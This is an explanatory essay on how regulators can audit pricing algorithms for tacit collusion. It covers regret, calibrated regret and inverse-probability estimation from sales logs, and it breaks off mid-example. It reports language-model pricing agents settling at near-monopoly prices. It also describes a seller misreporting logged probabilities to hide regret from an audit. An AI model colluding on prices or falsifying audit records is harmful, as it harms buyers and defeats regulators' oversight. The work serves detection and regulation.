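# Estimating counterfactual revenue from pricing logs to test learning algorithms for collusion

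## Regret, and why a pricing log does not contain it

A pricing algorithm is a program that sets a seller's prices and revises them as sales come in. Petrol stations, landlords and online retailers use such programs. Many of them learn by trying out prices, observing what each one earns, and moving towards those that have earned the most. Economists call it algorithmic collusion when several of these programs, each setting prices for a different seller, arrive at prices above the competitive level and keep them there. This can happen without anyone instructing the programs to do it. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Harrington (2018) imagines two managers who each install a learning program, unaware that the other has done the same. Prices fluctuate at first, then rise and settle, and both managers are pleased with the profits but can't explain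 them.

Harrington assumed this effect. Simulations have since produced it many times, recently with language models. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had inexpensive models from four providers set prices in a simulated market of four firms that could not communicate. When all four firms ran Claude, they captured 79 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over competitive pricing. The figure was 72 percent with Gemini, 24 percent with DeepSeek and zero with GPT, because GPT's prices drifted past the monopoly level and never settled. Lee also reports field evidence from German petrol retailing, where margins in local two-firm markets rose after both firms had adopted pricing software but not where only one had.

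American antitrust law does not easily apply to such cases, because courts want evidence of an agreement, which usually means evidence that the sellers communicated. Harrington proposed examining the pricing program itself, either by reading its code for forbidden pricing rules or by feeding it chosen market conditions and observing the prices it sets. Code review requires expensive experts and exposes trade secrets, and the source code of a neural network reveals little about the prices it will set. Simulated tests cover only a small fraction of the conditions a program will meet in use, and a program can pass the tests but break the rules afterwards, as Volkswagen's diesel engines did. Harrington had already conceded that reading the code of deep-learning systems would probably not help, and left open whether testing them would be practical.

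Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, proposed testing a seller's pricing log without inspecting its program. Under their criterion, a seller is not colluding if it prices close to its own best interest, given what its rivals charge and what buyers will pay, however its program works. They would fail a seller that persistently passes up profit by keeping its price high, even if it is only incompetent, on the ground that good pricing algorithms are easy to obtain. Any seller can meet this standard alone, without knowing what its rivals' programs do.

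So the regulator needs to know the seller's regret, which is how much profit the seller passed up. The regulator has to work this out from a log that lacks most of the necessary numbers.

### The market model

Sellers compete over T rounds, which might be hours or days. In each round, every seller posts one of k price levels. A seller's demand function xₜ gives the quantity it would sell in round t at each possible price, on a scale from 0 to 1. This quantity can be read as the probability that a buyer who arrives in that round buys from this seller. The demand function contains everything about the round that matters to the seller, including the effect of rivals' prices, so the seller's problem can be stated without listing those prices separately.

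The model assumes very little about demand. A higher price never sells more in the same round. Beyond that, xₜ may change from one round to the next in any way at all, even as if an adversary were choosing it. The cost c of supplying one unit stays the same throughout, and a seller posting price p in round t earns

uₜ(p) = (p − c) xₜ(p).

The algorithm assigns a probability πₜ(p) to each price level p and draws its price at random from this distribution. Learning algorithms normally randomize in this way because predictable choices can be exploited. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) proves that an opponent who can predict the next choice can make any deterministic algorithm earn less than the best fixed choice would have, by at least half the largest possible payoff per round.

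Profit depends on cost, which the regulator may not know, but for the purpose of estimation profit and revenue pose the same problem. Take a round in which the seller posted p and ask what it would have gained by posting q:

(q − c) xₜ(q) − (p − c) xₜ(p) = [q xₜ(q) − p xₜ(p)] − c [xₜ(q) − xₜ(p)].

The first bracket is the change in revenue and the second is the change in quantity, which the cost merely multiplies. Both brackets contain the same single unknown, xₜ(q), the quantity the seller would have sold at the price it did not post. Whoever can estimate that quantity has the revenue at q, and has the profit at q for any cost one cares to suppose. (Which cost to suppose is a separate difficulty, and a serious one.)

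### Two sellers and a square of buyers

Hartline and colleagues illustrate the model with a market small enough to work out by hand. Seller 1 has a cost of 0.1 and seller 2 a cost of 0.2. One buyer arrives in each round, with a value v₁ for the first seller's good and v₂ for the second's. The values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so the pair (v₁, v₂) is a random point in the unit square. The buyer chooses the good whose value exceeds its price by more, or buys nothing if neither value exceeds its price.

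Seller 1's demand follows from a short calculation. Suppose that p₁ is at most p₂, and consider a buyer whose surplus from seller 1 is s. That buyer prefers seller 1 as long as v₂ is below p₂ + s, which happens with probability p₂ + s until s reaches 1 − p₂, and with certainty after that. Adding up over all possible values of s gives

x(p₁) = (1 − p₂²)/2 + p₂ − p₁ when p₁ ≤ p₂.

If seller 1 is the dearer of the two, s runs out at 1 − p₁, before the certain region begins, and

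x(p₁) = (1 − p₁)²/2 + p₂(1 − p₁) when p₁ > p₂.

The competitive prices are about 0.50 for seller 1 and 0.55 for seller 2. At these prices, neither seller can earn more by changing only its own price, and they earn about 0.1595 and 0.1142 per round. Both competitive prices are well above cost because the goods differ and each seller has some buyers who prefer it.

Both sellers would earn more at higher prices. Hartline, Long and Zhang put the collusive prices at about 0.60 and 0.66. In a follow-up, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) restricted prices to steps of 0.05 and had two copies of Q-learning, a common algorithm that keeps a running score for each price, compete for a million rounds. In most of the hundred repetitions, the two copies settled at 0.60 and 0.65. At those prices, seller 1 earns 0.1694 and seller 2 earns 0.1221. Buyers face higher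 prices, and the share who buy nothing rises from 27.5 percent to 39 percent.

Now hold seller 2 at 0.65 and vary seller 1's price.

| Seller 1's price | Quantity sold | Revenue | Profit at cost 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.2888 | 0.1877 | 0.1588 |
| 0.60 | 0.3388 | 0.2033 | 0.1694 |
| 0.55 | 0.3888 | 0.2138 | 0.1749 |
| 0.50 | 0.4388 | 0.2194 | 0.1755 |
| 0.45 | 0.4888 | 0.2199 | 0.1711 |

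Against a rival at 0.65, the best price on the grid is 0.50, which earns a profit of 0.1755 per round. A seller that posts 0.60 earns 0.1694, so it gives up about 0.0061 per round, or roughly 3.6 percent of its profit. An audit has to be precise enough to detect a loss this small.

### Two ways of measuring the loss

Regret is the extra profit a seller would have earned by pricing differently. The theory of learning algorithms has two standard definitions of "differently". In both, pₜ is the price the seller posted in round t.

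Best-in-hindsight regret compares the seller's record with a history in which it posted one and the same price q in every round. It takes the most profitable such q:

best-in-hindsight regret = max over q of (1/T) Σₜ [uₜ(q) − uₜ(pₜ)].

Calibrated regret, which computer scientists also call swap regret, allows the alternative to depend on the price. A price remapping σ is a rule that replaces each price the seller used by some price, the same way every time: every 0.60 becomes 0.50, say, while every 0.45 stays as it was. Calibrated regret is the average profit lost by not having applied the best such rule:

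calibrated regret = max over σ of (1/T) Σₜ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)].

Calibrated regret is never smaller than best-in-hindsight regret, because one possible remapping sends every price to the same q. Another leaves every price unchanged, so calibrated regret is never negative, although best-in-hindsight regret can be. Hartline and colleagues base their audit on calibrated regret because a seller with private knowledge of demand can take part in a collusive scheme and still have no best-in-hindsight regret.

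For the audit itself they use a version that averages over the prices the algorithm might have drawn, weighting each by its probability, so that the luck of the draw drops out:

max over σ of (1/T) Σₜ Σₚ πₜ(p) [uₜ(σ(p)) − uₜ(p)].

If seller 1 posts 0.60 in every round against a rival at 0.65, there is only one price to remap, so all three formulas give 0.0061.

All three also hold the rivals' prices fixed. The alternative history changes only the seller's own price in round t and leaves every later round as it was. A seller might object that if it had cut its price to 0.50, its rival would have cut too, and the market would have settled at 0.50 and 0.55, where seller 1 earns 0.1595. It would have gained 0.0061 in one round and lost 0.0099 in every round afterwards. This is sound business reasoning, but it is also how a cartel holds together. Game theorists have long known that the threat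 of retaliation can sustain high prices as an equilibrium in a repeated market, and Hartline and colleagues class such equilibria as collusive. They leave retaliation out of the comparison, so a seller cannot use it to justify keeping its price high.

### What low regret implies when every seller has it

The case for testing regret rests on its connection with correlated equilibrium in the single-round game, where the sellers compete only once. A hypothetical mediator draws a combination of prices, one for each seller, from a joint distribution and privately tells each seller which price to post. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no seller, after learning its own price, can expect to earn more by posting a different one while the others post the prices they were given. Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the mediator draws each seller's price independently.

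Hartline gives a short proof connecting correlated equilibrium to regret. A mediator picks one of the T rounds in the market's history at random and suggests to each seller the price it posted in that round. A seller told "0.60" knows only that it posted 0.60 in the chosen round, so its expected gain from posting 0.50 instead is the average gain from that change over all the rounds in which it posted 0.60. Calibrated regret is the sum of the best such gains for each price the seller used, weighted by how often the seller used that price. If the sum is zero, the seller cannot expect to gain by disobeying any suggestion. The history of play is therefore a correlated equilibrium if and only if calibrated regret is zero for every seller. If the regrets are small but not zero, the result holds approximately, in that no seller could gain more than its regret, on average, by following any rule for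 disobeying the mediator.

In the two-seller market, the best-paying correlated equilibrium on the 0.05 grid is the pair 0.50 and 0.55, so the sellers cannot both have zero regret if they price at 0.60 and 0.65. At those prices, seller 1's regret is 0.0061 and seller 2's is 0.0074. A regulator that accepted regret of up to 0.01 would pass both sellers, so the threshold must be lower to flag these prices.

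The condition has to hold for every seller. If seller 2 stays at 0.65 and seller 1 drops to 0.50, seller 1 has no regret, but the market is still not in equilibrium because seller 2 earns 0.1063 and could earn 0.1142 at 0.55. Each seller's regret is measured by changing only that seller's price, so the regulator can test the sellers one at a time and see which of them has regret.

A test for collusion can be built on an equilibrium in which prices may move together, because prices can be correlated without collusion. Hartline and colleagues give the example of hotels in a business district. Demand is higher during the week, every hotel knows what day it is, and all of them charge more on a Tuesday without having colluded. Sellers who respond well to a market they all observe will tend to move their prices together, so a definition that forbade this would forbid good pricing. In *The Computable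 but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) prove that, for a broad class of learning algorithms, there are games in which play without calibrated regret unavoidably generates information that the players profit from. They criticise recent laws in California and New York on that ground, because the laws try to suppress implicit communication between pricing algorithms.

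### The empty cells

Calculating regret requires xₜ at prices the seller did not post, which even the seller does not know. At the end of each round, it learns only what it sold at the posted price. Computer scientists call this bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandits" in casinos, because a gambler sees only what the chosen slot machine paid. Under full feedback, the easier case, the learner would see the payoff of every option after each round. The gaps in a pricing log are therefore no sign of concealment, since an honest seller with careful records would have them too.

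Suppose that seller 2 charges 0.65 in rounds 1, 3 and 4 and holds a sale at 0.30 in rounds 2 and 5. Seller 1 posts 0.60 on the ordinary days and 0.45 on the sale days. Its log of quantities sold, with four of the price levels shown, looks like this:

| Round | at 0.45 | at 0.50 | at 0.55 | at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ? | ? | ? | 0.339 |
| 2 | 0.316 | ? | ? | ? |
| 3 | ? | ? | ? | 0.339 |
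| 4 | ? | ? | ? | 0.339 |
| 5 | 0.316 | ? | ? | ? |

The log fills five of the table's twenty cells. With k possible prices, a log fills one cell in every k, so about 95 percent of the table is missing on the 2025 simulation's grid of 19 prices.

Someone who knew seller 2's prices and the distribution of buyers' values could use the demand formula to replace the question marks, then calculate seller 1's regret. Seller 1 earned 0.1459 per round. Posting 0.50 throughout would have earned 0.1493, so its best-in-hindsight regret is 0.0034. Replacing every 0.60 with 0.50 and keeping every 0.45 would have earned 0.1496, so its calibrated regret is about 0.0037. A regulator who holds only the log cannot do this calculation, because the log contains neither seller 2's prices nor the buyers' values.

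Filling the gaps in the 0.45 column with what the seller sold in rounds when it did post 0.45 gives badly wrong results here. The log shows sales of 0.316 at 0.45 and 0.339 at 0.60, so sales appear to rise with price. This happens because the seller posted its low price on exactly the days when its rival was cheaper still, which makes the low price look worse than it is. A regulator who pooled the rounds would conclude that 0.60 is much the better price, earning 0.169 against 0.111, and that the seller should have posted it on the sale days as well. The regulator would then estimate regret at about 0.023 per round, more than six times the true figure, and would misidentify the seller's mistake. On the sale days 0.60 would have earned only 0.100, and the seller's real mistake was to charge too much on the ordinary days. This problem is normal in pricing logs because real sellers adjust their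 prices to conditions all the time.

Knowing that demand falls with price doesn't help much either. In round 1 the seller sold 0.339 at a price of 0.60, so at 0.50 it would have sold between 0.339 and 1. Its profit would then have been between 0.136 and 0.40, compared with the 0.169 it actually made. The true gain from switching was 0.006, but the bounds range from a loss of 0.034 to a gain of 0.23.

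Better access to the pricing program would not supply the missing counterfactual revenues. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) point out that a price history traces a single path through a pricing policy, and they study a regulator who can also query the frozen program about situations that never arose. Such queries show what the program would have charged but not what buyers would have bought, so Eschenbaum and Meylahn look for signs of collusion in the structure of the program's responses, without estimating demand.

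Hartline and colleagues name this as one of two obstacles to reading regret off a log. The other is that a log covers a finite number of rounds. A seller that is still learning has to try poor prices to find out that they are poor, so some regret is innocent at any given moment. A good algorithm is guaranteed to have vanishing average regret, meaning that the average tends to zero as the number of rounds grows without limit. Algorithms with this guarantee for calibrated regret exist, need only bandit feedback, and work whatever the rivals do, so Hartline and colleagues think it fair to demand vanishing calibrated regret of every seller. But a finite log cannot show whether a seller's regret will vanish. A calibrated regret of 0.0037 after five rounds is compatible with a seller that will soon correct itself and with one that never will. Their audit therefore tests whether average regret over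 the T recorded rounds is below a set level, which a finite log can show.

The algorithm's own randomness makes it possible to estimate the revenue that other prices would have earned. If the log also records the probability with which the algorithm drew each price, the rounds in which it drew 0.50 can represent those in which it could have drawn 0.50 but did not. Each sale must be weighted by the inverse of the probability of drawing the price that produced it.

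## Which alternative history the test compares against

Regret is the difference between what a seller earned and what it would have earned in some alternative history, so the regulator must choose that history before estimating anything. Hartline and colleagues hold the rivals' prices fixed, allow a separate replacement for each price the seller used, and judge only the run recorded in the log, not what the algorithm might have done with different random draws. Reversing any of these three choices would change which sellers pass, and for two of them the regulator would then need a number it could not realistically get from a log.

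### Whether rivals may react

Calibrated regret changes the seller's price in one round at a time and leaves the later rounds as they were. If the rival watches the seller's prices, the resulting history might be impossible in a real market, because a rival that saw a price of 0.50 in round 8 might have charged something else in round 9.

Policy regret lets the rival respond. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, study this measure, which Arora and other co-authors had introduced in 2012. Write uₜ(p₁, …, pₜ) for the profit in round t of a seller that has posted the prices p₁ to pₜ so far, so that the rival's reactions to the earlier prices are already included. Then

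policy regret = max over q of (1/T) Σₜ [uₜ(q, …, q) − uₜ(p₁, …, pₜ)].

The first term is the profit a seller would have earned if it had charged q from the start and its rivals had responded to q. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) calls policy regret the natural benchmark against opponents who adapt strategically. That is surely right for a seller deciding how to price.

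Policy regret is a poor benchmark for a regulator, because high prices sustained by threats can have zero policy regret. Suppose seller 2 posts 0.65 as long as seller 1 has always posted 0.60, and switches permanently to 0.55 once seller 1 posts any other price. If seller 1 had charged 0.50 from the start, it would have gained a little in the first round and lost more in every later round. No other fixed price beats 0.60 over more than one round, so seller 1's policy regret is zero. In the one-round comparison, seller 2 stays at 0.65 throughout, so the regret is 0.0061 per round, as before.

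Arora and colleagues give a simple numerical example of the same situation. A player who repeats the move it made in the last two rounds earns ½. If it switches after two identical moves, it earns 1 in that round but then nothing until its last two moves are identical again. The best plan is never to switch. Yet in every round of that plan a switch would have earned 1, so the player's best-in-hindsight regret is ½ per round while its policy regret is zero. Only players who earn very little have vanishing best-in-hindsight regret, so in this game a low value of either measure means a high value of the other.

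Arora and colleagues regard such an opponent as artificial because it is designed only to cause regret. They prove a more reassuring result for two self-interested players whose learning algorithms are stable, meaning that they barely respond to a change in the opponent's last few moves. If such players have vanishing best-in-hindsight regret, their policy regret vanishes too. The reverse does not hold, because play without policy regret can settle in a strictly larger set of outcomes. In a market of such learners, a regulator who switched to policy regret would flag no additional sellers and would pass some that fail the one-round comparison.

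The "folk theorems" of repeated games show how large the extra set of outcomes can be. If the same sellers meet often enough, almost any split of profits can be an equilibrium, as long as each seller gets at least what it could secure with all the others against it. Sellers keep to the arrangement because each expects punishment if it departs. In the running example, seller 1 can make a matching threat to drop to 0.50 for good if seller 2 ever leaves 0.65. Seller 2 would then gain 0.0074 in the round it undercut and lose 0.0079 in every round afterwards. With no known last round, neither seller has a reason to cut its price. Both threats are believable because 0.50 and 0.55 are best replies to each other, so neither seller would lose by carrying out its threat.

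Hartline and colleagues conclude from a folk theorem for finitely repeated games that, if the horizon is long enough, an equilibrium can come arbitrarily close to any stable collusive outcome. A rule that excused every such equilibrium would therefore excuse every stable cartel. For this reason, they count high prices sustained by threats as collusion and consider algorithms that minimise policy regret a problem in pricing, even though these are natural algorithms for a seller to use.

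In other settings the same property is desirable. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, propose a measure related to policy regret in which the alternative can be a strategy that reacts to the opponent. Their leading example is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Players who minimise ordinary regret end up defecting and earn 0.2 per round. Players who both follow tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, earn 0.6. Tit-for-tat has persistent regret under the ordinary measure, but its regret vanishes under the new one. Liu and colleagues present this as an advantage, and report experiments in which minimising the new measure leads to more cooperative play.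 But if "cooperate" means "post the high price", the two players are a cartel, and their cooperation harms buyers, who are not represented in the game.

American courts have taken seriously the objection that a seller who expects retaliation has good reason to keep its price up. Hartline and colleagues cite a 1988 case in which Judge Breyer described parallel pricing of this kind as undesirable but thought it nearly impossible to remedy. He asked how anyone could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors".

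They reply that a seller can keep its calibrated regret low whatever its rivals do, so a court would have something definite to order. Hartline adds in his review that people may reasonably disagree about what to call collusion. A seller that holds its price high so that others will follow looks exactly like one that posts a high price out of ignorance. Neither seller is competing, though, and competitive behaviour is easy to define. He calls high prices that are an equilibrium only of the repeated game "definitely not competitive".

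This reply means accepting that a seller may lose money by complying. But the seller would lose exactly the profit that the threats had protected, so a rule that spared sellers that loss would have to leave the collusive prices in place.

Policy regret would also be practically impossible to estimate from a log. The one-round comparison needs rounds in which the algorithm posted 0.50, each weighted by the inverse of the probability of posting that price. In the simulation that Hartline and colleagues ran in 2025, each seller had 19 prices to choose from and explored in 1 percent of rounds. If exploration picks evenly among the prices, it chooses any given price with probability 0.01/19, or once in 1,900 rounds on average. A log of a million rounds would then contain about 526 such rounds, which is a small but usable sample.

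To see how a rival reacts to 0.50, the regulator needs the algorithm to have posted 0.50 in at least two consecutive rounds, because only the second round can contain the reaction to the first. Liu and colleagues write the probability of a whole history as the product of the probabilities of its rounds, so the weights multiply too. If the algorithm posts 0.50 only when exploring, two such rounds in a row have a probability of about 2.8 in ten million. A million rounds contain 0.28 such pairs on average, so most logs of that length would have none. Any pair that did appear would have a weight of 3.6 million, more than three times the number of rounds in the log. If the rival waits two rounds before reacting, the regulator needs three such rounds in a row, which have a probability of one in 6.9 billion. If the rival never stops punishing a price cut, its reaction can depend on the market's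 whole history.

A regulator also could not fairly demand low policy regret of every seller. Arora and colleagues repeat a result from the 2012 work that, against some opponents that react to its actions, every learning algorithm has policy regret that never vanishes. For example, a rival might decide whether to be friendly or hostile forever based only on the seller's first price. The seller has to post that price before it has learned anything, and nothing it learns later can change the rival's decision.

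### One price throughout, or a replacement for each price

The regulator holds the rivals' prices fixed but must still choose which alternative prices to compare with those the seller posted. Best-in-hindsight regret uses a single price for all rounds, while calibrated regret uses a rule that maps each posted price to a replacement. The difference matters most when the seller knows something about its buyers, and Hartline and colleagues give an example where only calibrated regret leads to the correct conclusion.

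This example uses the usual two sellers and square of buyers, except that seller 1 knows in advance whether a buyer is low-value, meaning that v₁ and v₂ are both 0.5 or less. A quarter of buyers are low-value. Seller 2 charges everyone 0.66. Seller 1 charges low-value buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. The table shows seller 1's profit per round, averaged over all buyers, next to the highest profit it could have earned under each benchmark.

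| Seller 1's pricing | Profit from low-value buyers | Profit from other buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it did: 0.30 and 0.66 | 0.0200 | 0.1580 | 0.1780 |
| Best single price: 0.52 | 0 | 0.1773 | 0.1773 |
| Best remapping: 0.30 and 0.52 | 0.0200 | 0.1773 | 0.1973 |

The best single price, 0.52, would have earned slightly less than seller 1 did, so seller 1's best-in-hindsight regret is −0.0007 and a test based on that measure would pass it. Seller 1 gives up 0.0193 by colluding with seller 2 instead of undercutting it for the better-off buyers. But its knowledge of the buyers lets it earn 0.0200 from those with low values, who would have brought in nothing at 0.52, and this gain offsets the loss. Charging low-value buyers 0.30 is good pricing and is unrelated to the high price the other buyers face.

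Calibrated regret separates the two because a remapping can change every 0.66 and leave every 0.30 alone. Changing the 0.66s to 0.60, the replacement that Hartline and colleagues mention, would have added 0.0131 per round to the seller's profit. Changing them to 0.52 would have added 0.0193, nearly 11 percent of that profit.

The regulator doesn't need to know what seller 1 knew about its buyers, or even whether it knew anything. A seller that uses its information will charge different prices in different circumstances, so the regulator can group the rounds by price and ask whether the seller could have done better in each group. But if a seller has useful information and charges everyone the same price anyway, the test cannot check whether it could have done better by using that information.

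In their 2025 follow-up, Hartline and colleagues prove that best-in-hindsight regret is inadequate even in markets where no seller has private information. Their theorem concerns mean-based learners, a family that includes several standard algorithms. A mean-based learner keeps a running total, over all past rounds, of what each price would have earned, and hardly ever posts a price whose total is clearly below the highest. In one such market, with stable demand, a rival can lead any mean-based learner to prices above the competitive level for a constant fraction of the rounds. Both sellers earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, and both have vanishing best-in-hindsight regret.

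The proof constructs a market with costs of zero and possible prices of 0, 1, 2 and 3, although no seller has any use for 0. The best-paying correlated equilibrium is for both sellers to post 2, which earns seller 1 a profit of 1.23 per round and seller 2 a profit of 0.77. Seller 2 is the mean-based learner. Seller 1 posts 1 for, say, 1,000 rounds and then 3 for another 1,100. This is what each of seller 2's prices would earn, leaving aside a tiny tie-breaking term that favours price 1 in the early rounds:

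| Seller 2's price | Per round while seller 1 posts 1 | Per round while seller 1 posts 3 | Total over 2,100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.385 | 0.795 | 1,259.5 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 1.230 | 1,653.0 |
| 3 | 0.385 | 1.155 | 1,655.5 |

During the first 1,000 rounds, prices 1 and 3 are nearly level, and the tie-breaker makes seller 2 post 1. Price 2 falls 85 behind both. When seller 1 jumps to 3, price 3 takes the lead almost at once, and seller 2 switches to it. Seller 2's best reply is now price 2, which earns 0.075 more per round than price 3, but making up the deficit of 85 would take 1,133 rounds, and seller 1 stops after 1,100. Seller 2 therefore posts 3 for nearly the whole second phase, because its choice still depends on results from the first.

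Over the 2,100 rounds, seller 1 earns about 2,644, compared with 2,583 in the equilibrium, and seller 2 earns about 1,655, compared with 1,617. The best single price in hindsight for both sellers was 3, which would have earned them practically the same amounts, so their best-in-hindsight regret is practically zero. Earlier constructions of this kind left the manipulating player with regret that a test could have found, but in this one the manipulator would also pass the test.

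Under the calibrated measure, both sellers have regret. Seller 1 should have replaced every price of 1 with 2, which would have earned it 0.77 instead of 0.615 in each of the first 1,000 rounds. It gave up that revenue to set up the scheme. Its calibrated regret, averaged over all rounds, is about 0.074. Seller 2 should have replaced every price of 3 with 2, and its calibrated regret is about 0.039.

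A learner that minimises calibrated regret would not have fallen for this particular trick. As Hartline explains, such a learner keeps a separate tally for the rounds in which it posted each price. When seller 2 moves up to 3, the tally for price 3 starts afresh and contains only rounds in which seller 1 is also at 3. Price 2 looks better in that tally straight away, and the old deficit of 85 belongs to a different one. (A rival can still lead one seller without calibrated regret to high prices in some markets, but the rival then has calibrated regret itself.)

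Buyers in this example pay 2.4 percent more than in the equilibrium, a smaller harm than the theorem may suggest. Every buyer buys from one of the sellers, and costs are zero, so total profit equals what buyers pay. They pay 1 in nearly half the rounds and 3 in the rest, which averages 2.05, compared with 2 in the equilibrium. The theorem shows that best-in-hindsight regret can miss prices held above the competitive level even in the simplest conditions, which is reason enough for a regulator to prefer calibrated regret. It does not establish how often this kind of manipulation happens or how much it costs buyers.

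### The run or the algorithm

A learning algorithm draws its prices at random, and each draw affects the probabilities it uses later. If a seller tries 0.50 in round 3 and sells well, it may spend the next month near 0.50. If it had drawn 0.70, the month might have gone quite differently. "The seller's regret" can therefore mean either the regret of the run that took place, given the posting probabilities the algorithm arrived at in that run, or the algorithm's regret averaged over all the runs it could have produced in the same market. Theorists normally mean the average when they prove that an algorithm is good, and a regulator deciding whether to approve or ban a piece of software would presumably want it too.

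Hartline and colleagues prove that no method can reliably estimate the algorithm's regret from a log, however long. The proof needs only a program that flips a coin. If seller 2 stays at 0.65, a program for seller 1 that always posts 0.60 has a regret of 0.0061, and one that always posts 0.50 has none. A third program secretly flips a fair coin before the first round to choose which of these two to copy in every round. Its regret, averaged over the coin flip, is about 0.0031.

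Suppose the log shows 0.60 in every round. The right answer is 0.0061 if the log came from the program that always posts 0.60, and 0.0031 if it came from the coin-flipping program. The two logs are identical, so any method must give the same answer for both and be wrong about at least one. More rounds don't help, because the coin was flipped only once, before the log began, and the log has no data from the other outcome. Exploration doesn't help either, because even if both programs gave every price a small probability in every round, the log would still cover only one outcome of the coin flip.

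To learn the algorithm's regret, the regulator would have to restart the algorithm many times in the same market or read its code. Restarting it in the same market is impossible outside a simulation, and reading the code brings back the difficulties that led Hartline and colleagues to audit logs. Their test therefore evaluates the run rather than the algorithm. They accept the awkward consequence that, even with evidence that a seller's program flips such a coin, the regulator should not flag the seller if the coin came up on the competitive side. They call their definition consequentialist because it depends on how the seller actually priced, not on what kind of program set the prices.

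The pass is defensible because buyers in that run paid competitive prices, and had the coin come up the other way, the collusion would have appeared in the log. Some will still find it too lenient, since the seller was willing to collude and was only lucky. A limitation is that the same program may pass this year and collude the next, after different draws or against a different rival, so a certificate for the software would mean little. Hartline and colleagues therefore envisage a legal standard under which the algorithms in use must keep passing the test.

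Judging the run also makes the statistics manageable. The regulator can take each round's posting probabilities from the log as given, without asking how the algorithm chose them. The only randomness left in the estimate is then the draw of a price in each round, and the probabilities of that draw are known.

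## Estimating sales at other prices from how often they were tried

Off-policy evaluation uses data logged under one decision rule to estimate how another would have performed. Internet companies use it to judge a new recommendation or advertising system from the clicks the old one collected. A regulator with a pricing log has the same problem, because the seller's algorithm nearly always posted 0.60 and the regulator wants to know what 0.50 would have earned. The method works only if the old rule made its choices partly at random, with known probabilities.

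### Letting a few rounds stand for the rest

Suppose the algorithm had one chance in ten of posting 0.50 in every round. It will have posted 0.50 in about a tenth of the rounds, and only chance decided which ones. Each of them can stand for itself and nine others, so the regulator multiplies its sales by ten. The inverse-probability estimator does this separately for each round and each price q:

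x̂ₜ(q) = xₜ(q) / πₜ(q) if the seller posted q in round t, and 0 if it posted any other price.

*Insurance Pricing Optimization via Off-Policy Evaluation* (Günther, Semenovich and Wüthrich, 2026) traces the idea to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Horvitz and Thompson. Hartline and colleagues base their audit on this idea.

In any single round the estimate is useless. If the seller sells 0.439 at a price of 0.50, the estimate for that round is 4.39, although no quantity in the model can exceed 1. If the seller posts another price, the estimate is zero. But the two errors balance exactly:

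E[x̂ₜ(q)] = πₜ(q) · [xₜ(q) / πₜ(q)] + [1 − πₜ(q)] · 0

= xₜ(q).

The posting probability cancels, which makes the estimate unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over the possible draws.

The draw of the price in round t is the only random event in this proof. By the time of the draw, the algorithm has fixed its probabilities for the round, and rivals and buyers have fixed the demand function, though nobody knows it. The algorithm may have set its probabilities in any way, including by learning from every earlier sale. Demand may also change in any way from one round to the next, because the proof applies to each round separately. Averaged over the log, the estimates give the quantity the seller would have sold at q in those particular rounds.

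A learning algorithm makes the rounds depend on each other, since a lucky sale at 0.50 today raises the chance that it posts 0.50 tomorrow. But the expected error in the next round is zero whatever happened before, so the errors of different rounds are uncorrelated, and the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. The regulator can therefore calculate the precision of the estimate as if the rounds were independent.

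The cancellation fails if πₜ(q) is zero, because the seller never posts q in that round, so the estimate is zero regardless of demand. For now, we assume that every price had some chance of being posted in every round.

### What the seller has to record

For each round, Hartline and colleagues require the probability of every price, the price posted and the quantity sold. The estimator divides only by the probability of the posted price. The regulator needs the other probabilities because the audit's regret formula averages over all the prices the algorithm might have drawn.

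Companies that evaluate their own systems can easily obtain these probabilities. *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (Agarwal, Basu and colleagues, 2017) calls their availability a very mild assumption, because a company can keep the code of its old systems. But a regulator has to get the probabilities from the seller, who has an interest in the result.

A dishonest seller could defeat the audit by misreporting its probabilities, even if every price and sale in the log is accurate. Suppose, as in the five-round log earlier, that seller 2 charges 0.65 on three days in five (ordinary days) and 0.30 on the other two (sale days), while seller 1 normally posts 0.60 on ordinary days and 0.45 on sale days. At 0.50, seller 1 would sell 0.439 on an ordinary day and 0.275 on a sale day, or 0.373 on average. Seller 1 records a 1 percent chance of posting 0.50 every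 day, but actually posts it 2.5 percent of the time on sale days and never on ordinary days. The overall frequency is still 1 percent, so simply counting how often 0.50 was posted would not detect the misreporting. Because every sale at 0.50 happens on a sale day, the estimate of average sales is 0.275 instead of 0.373. The regulator would conclude that a constant price of 0.50 earns 0.110 per round, less than the 0.146 the seller earned. The true figure is 0.149, so the estimate hides the seller's regret.

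The draw must therefore be independent of everything that affects sales in that round, except what the recorded probabilities already take into account. Hartline and colleagues assume that the seller actually draws its price from the recorded distribution, and say that modern cryptography makes it easy for the seller to commit to this and convince the regulator. For example, the seller could seal its probabilities before each round, then pick the price using a public random number that neither it nor the regulator controls.

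### The bias in a plain average

The probabilities are needed because learning algorithms constantly change how likely they are to post 0.50, and they raise that probability when the price is selling well. If the probability never changed, we could simply average the quantities sold whenever the seller posted 0.50.

Suppose that in a log of 100,000 rounds, demand at a certain price is high half the time and low the other half. The algorithm responds by posting that price less often when demand is low.

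| | High demand | Low demand |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Quantity sold at the price | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Posting probability | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Expected number of trials | 5,000 | 500 |
| Rounds that each trial stands for | 10 | 100 |

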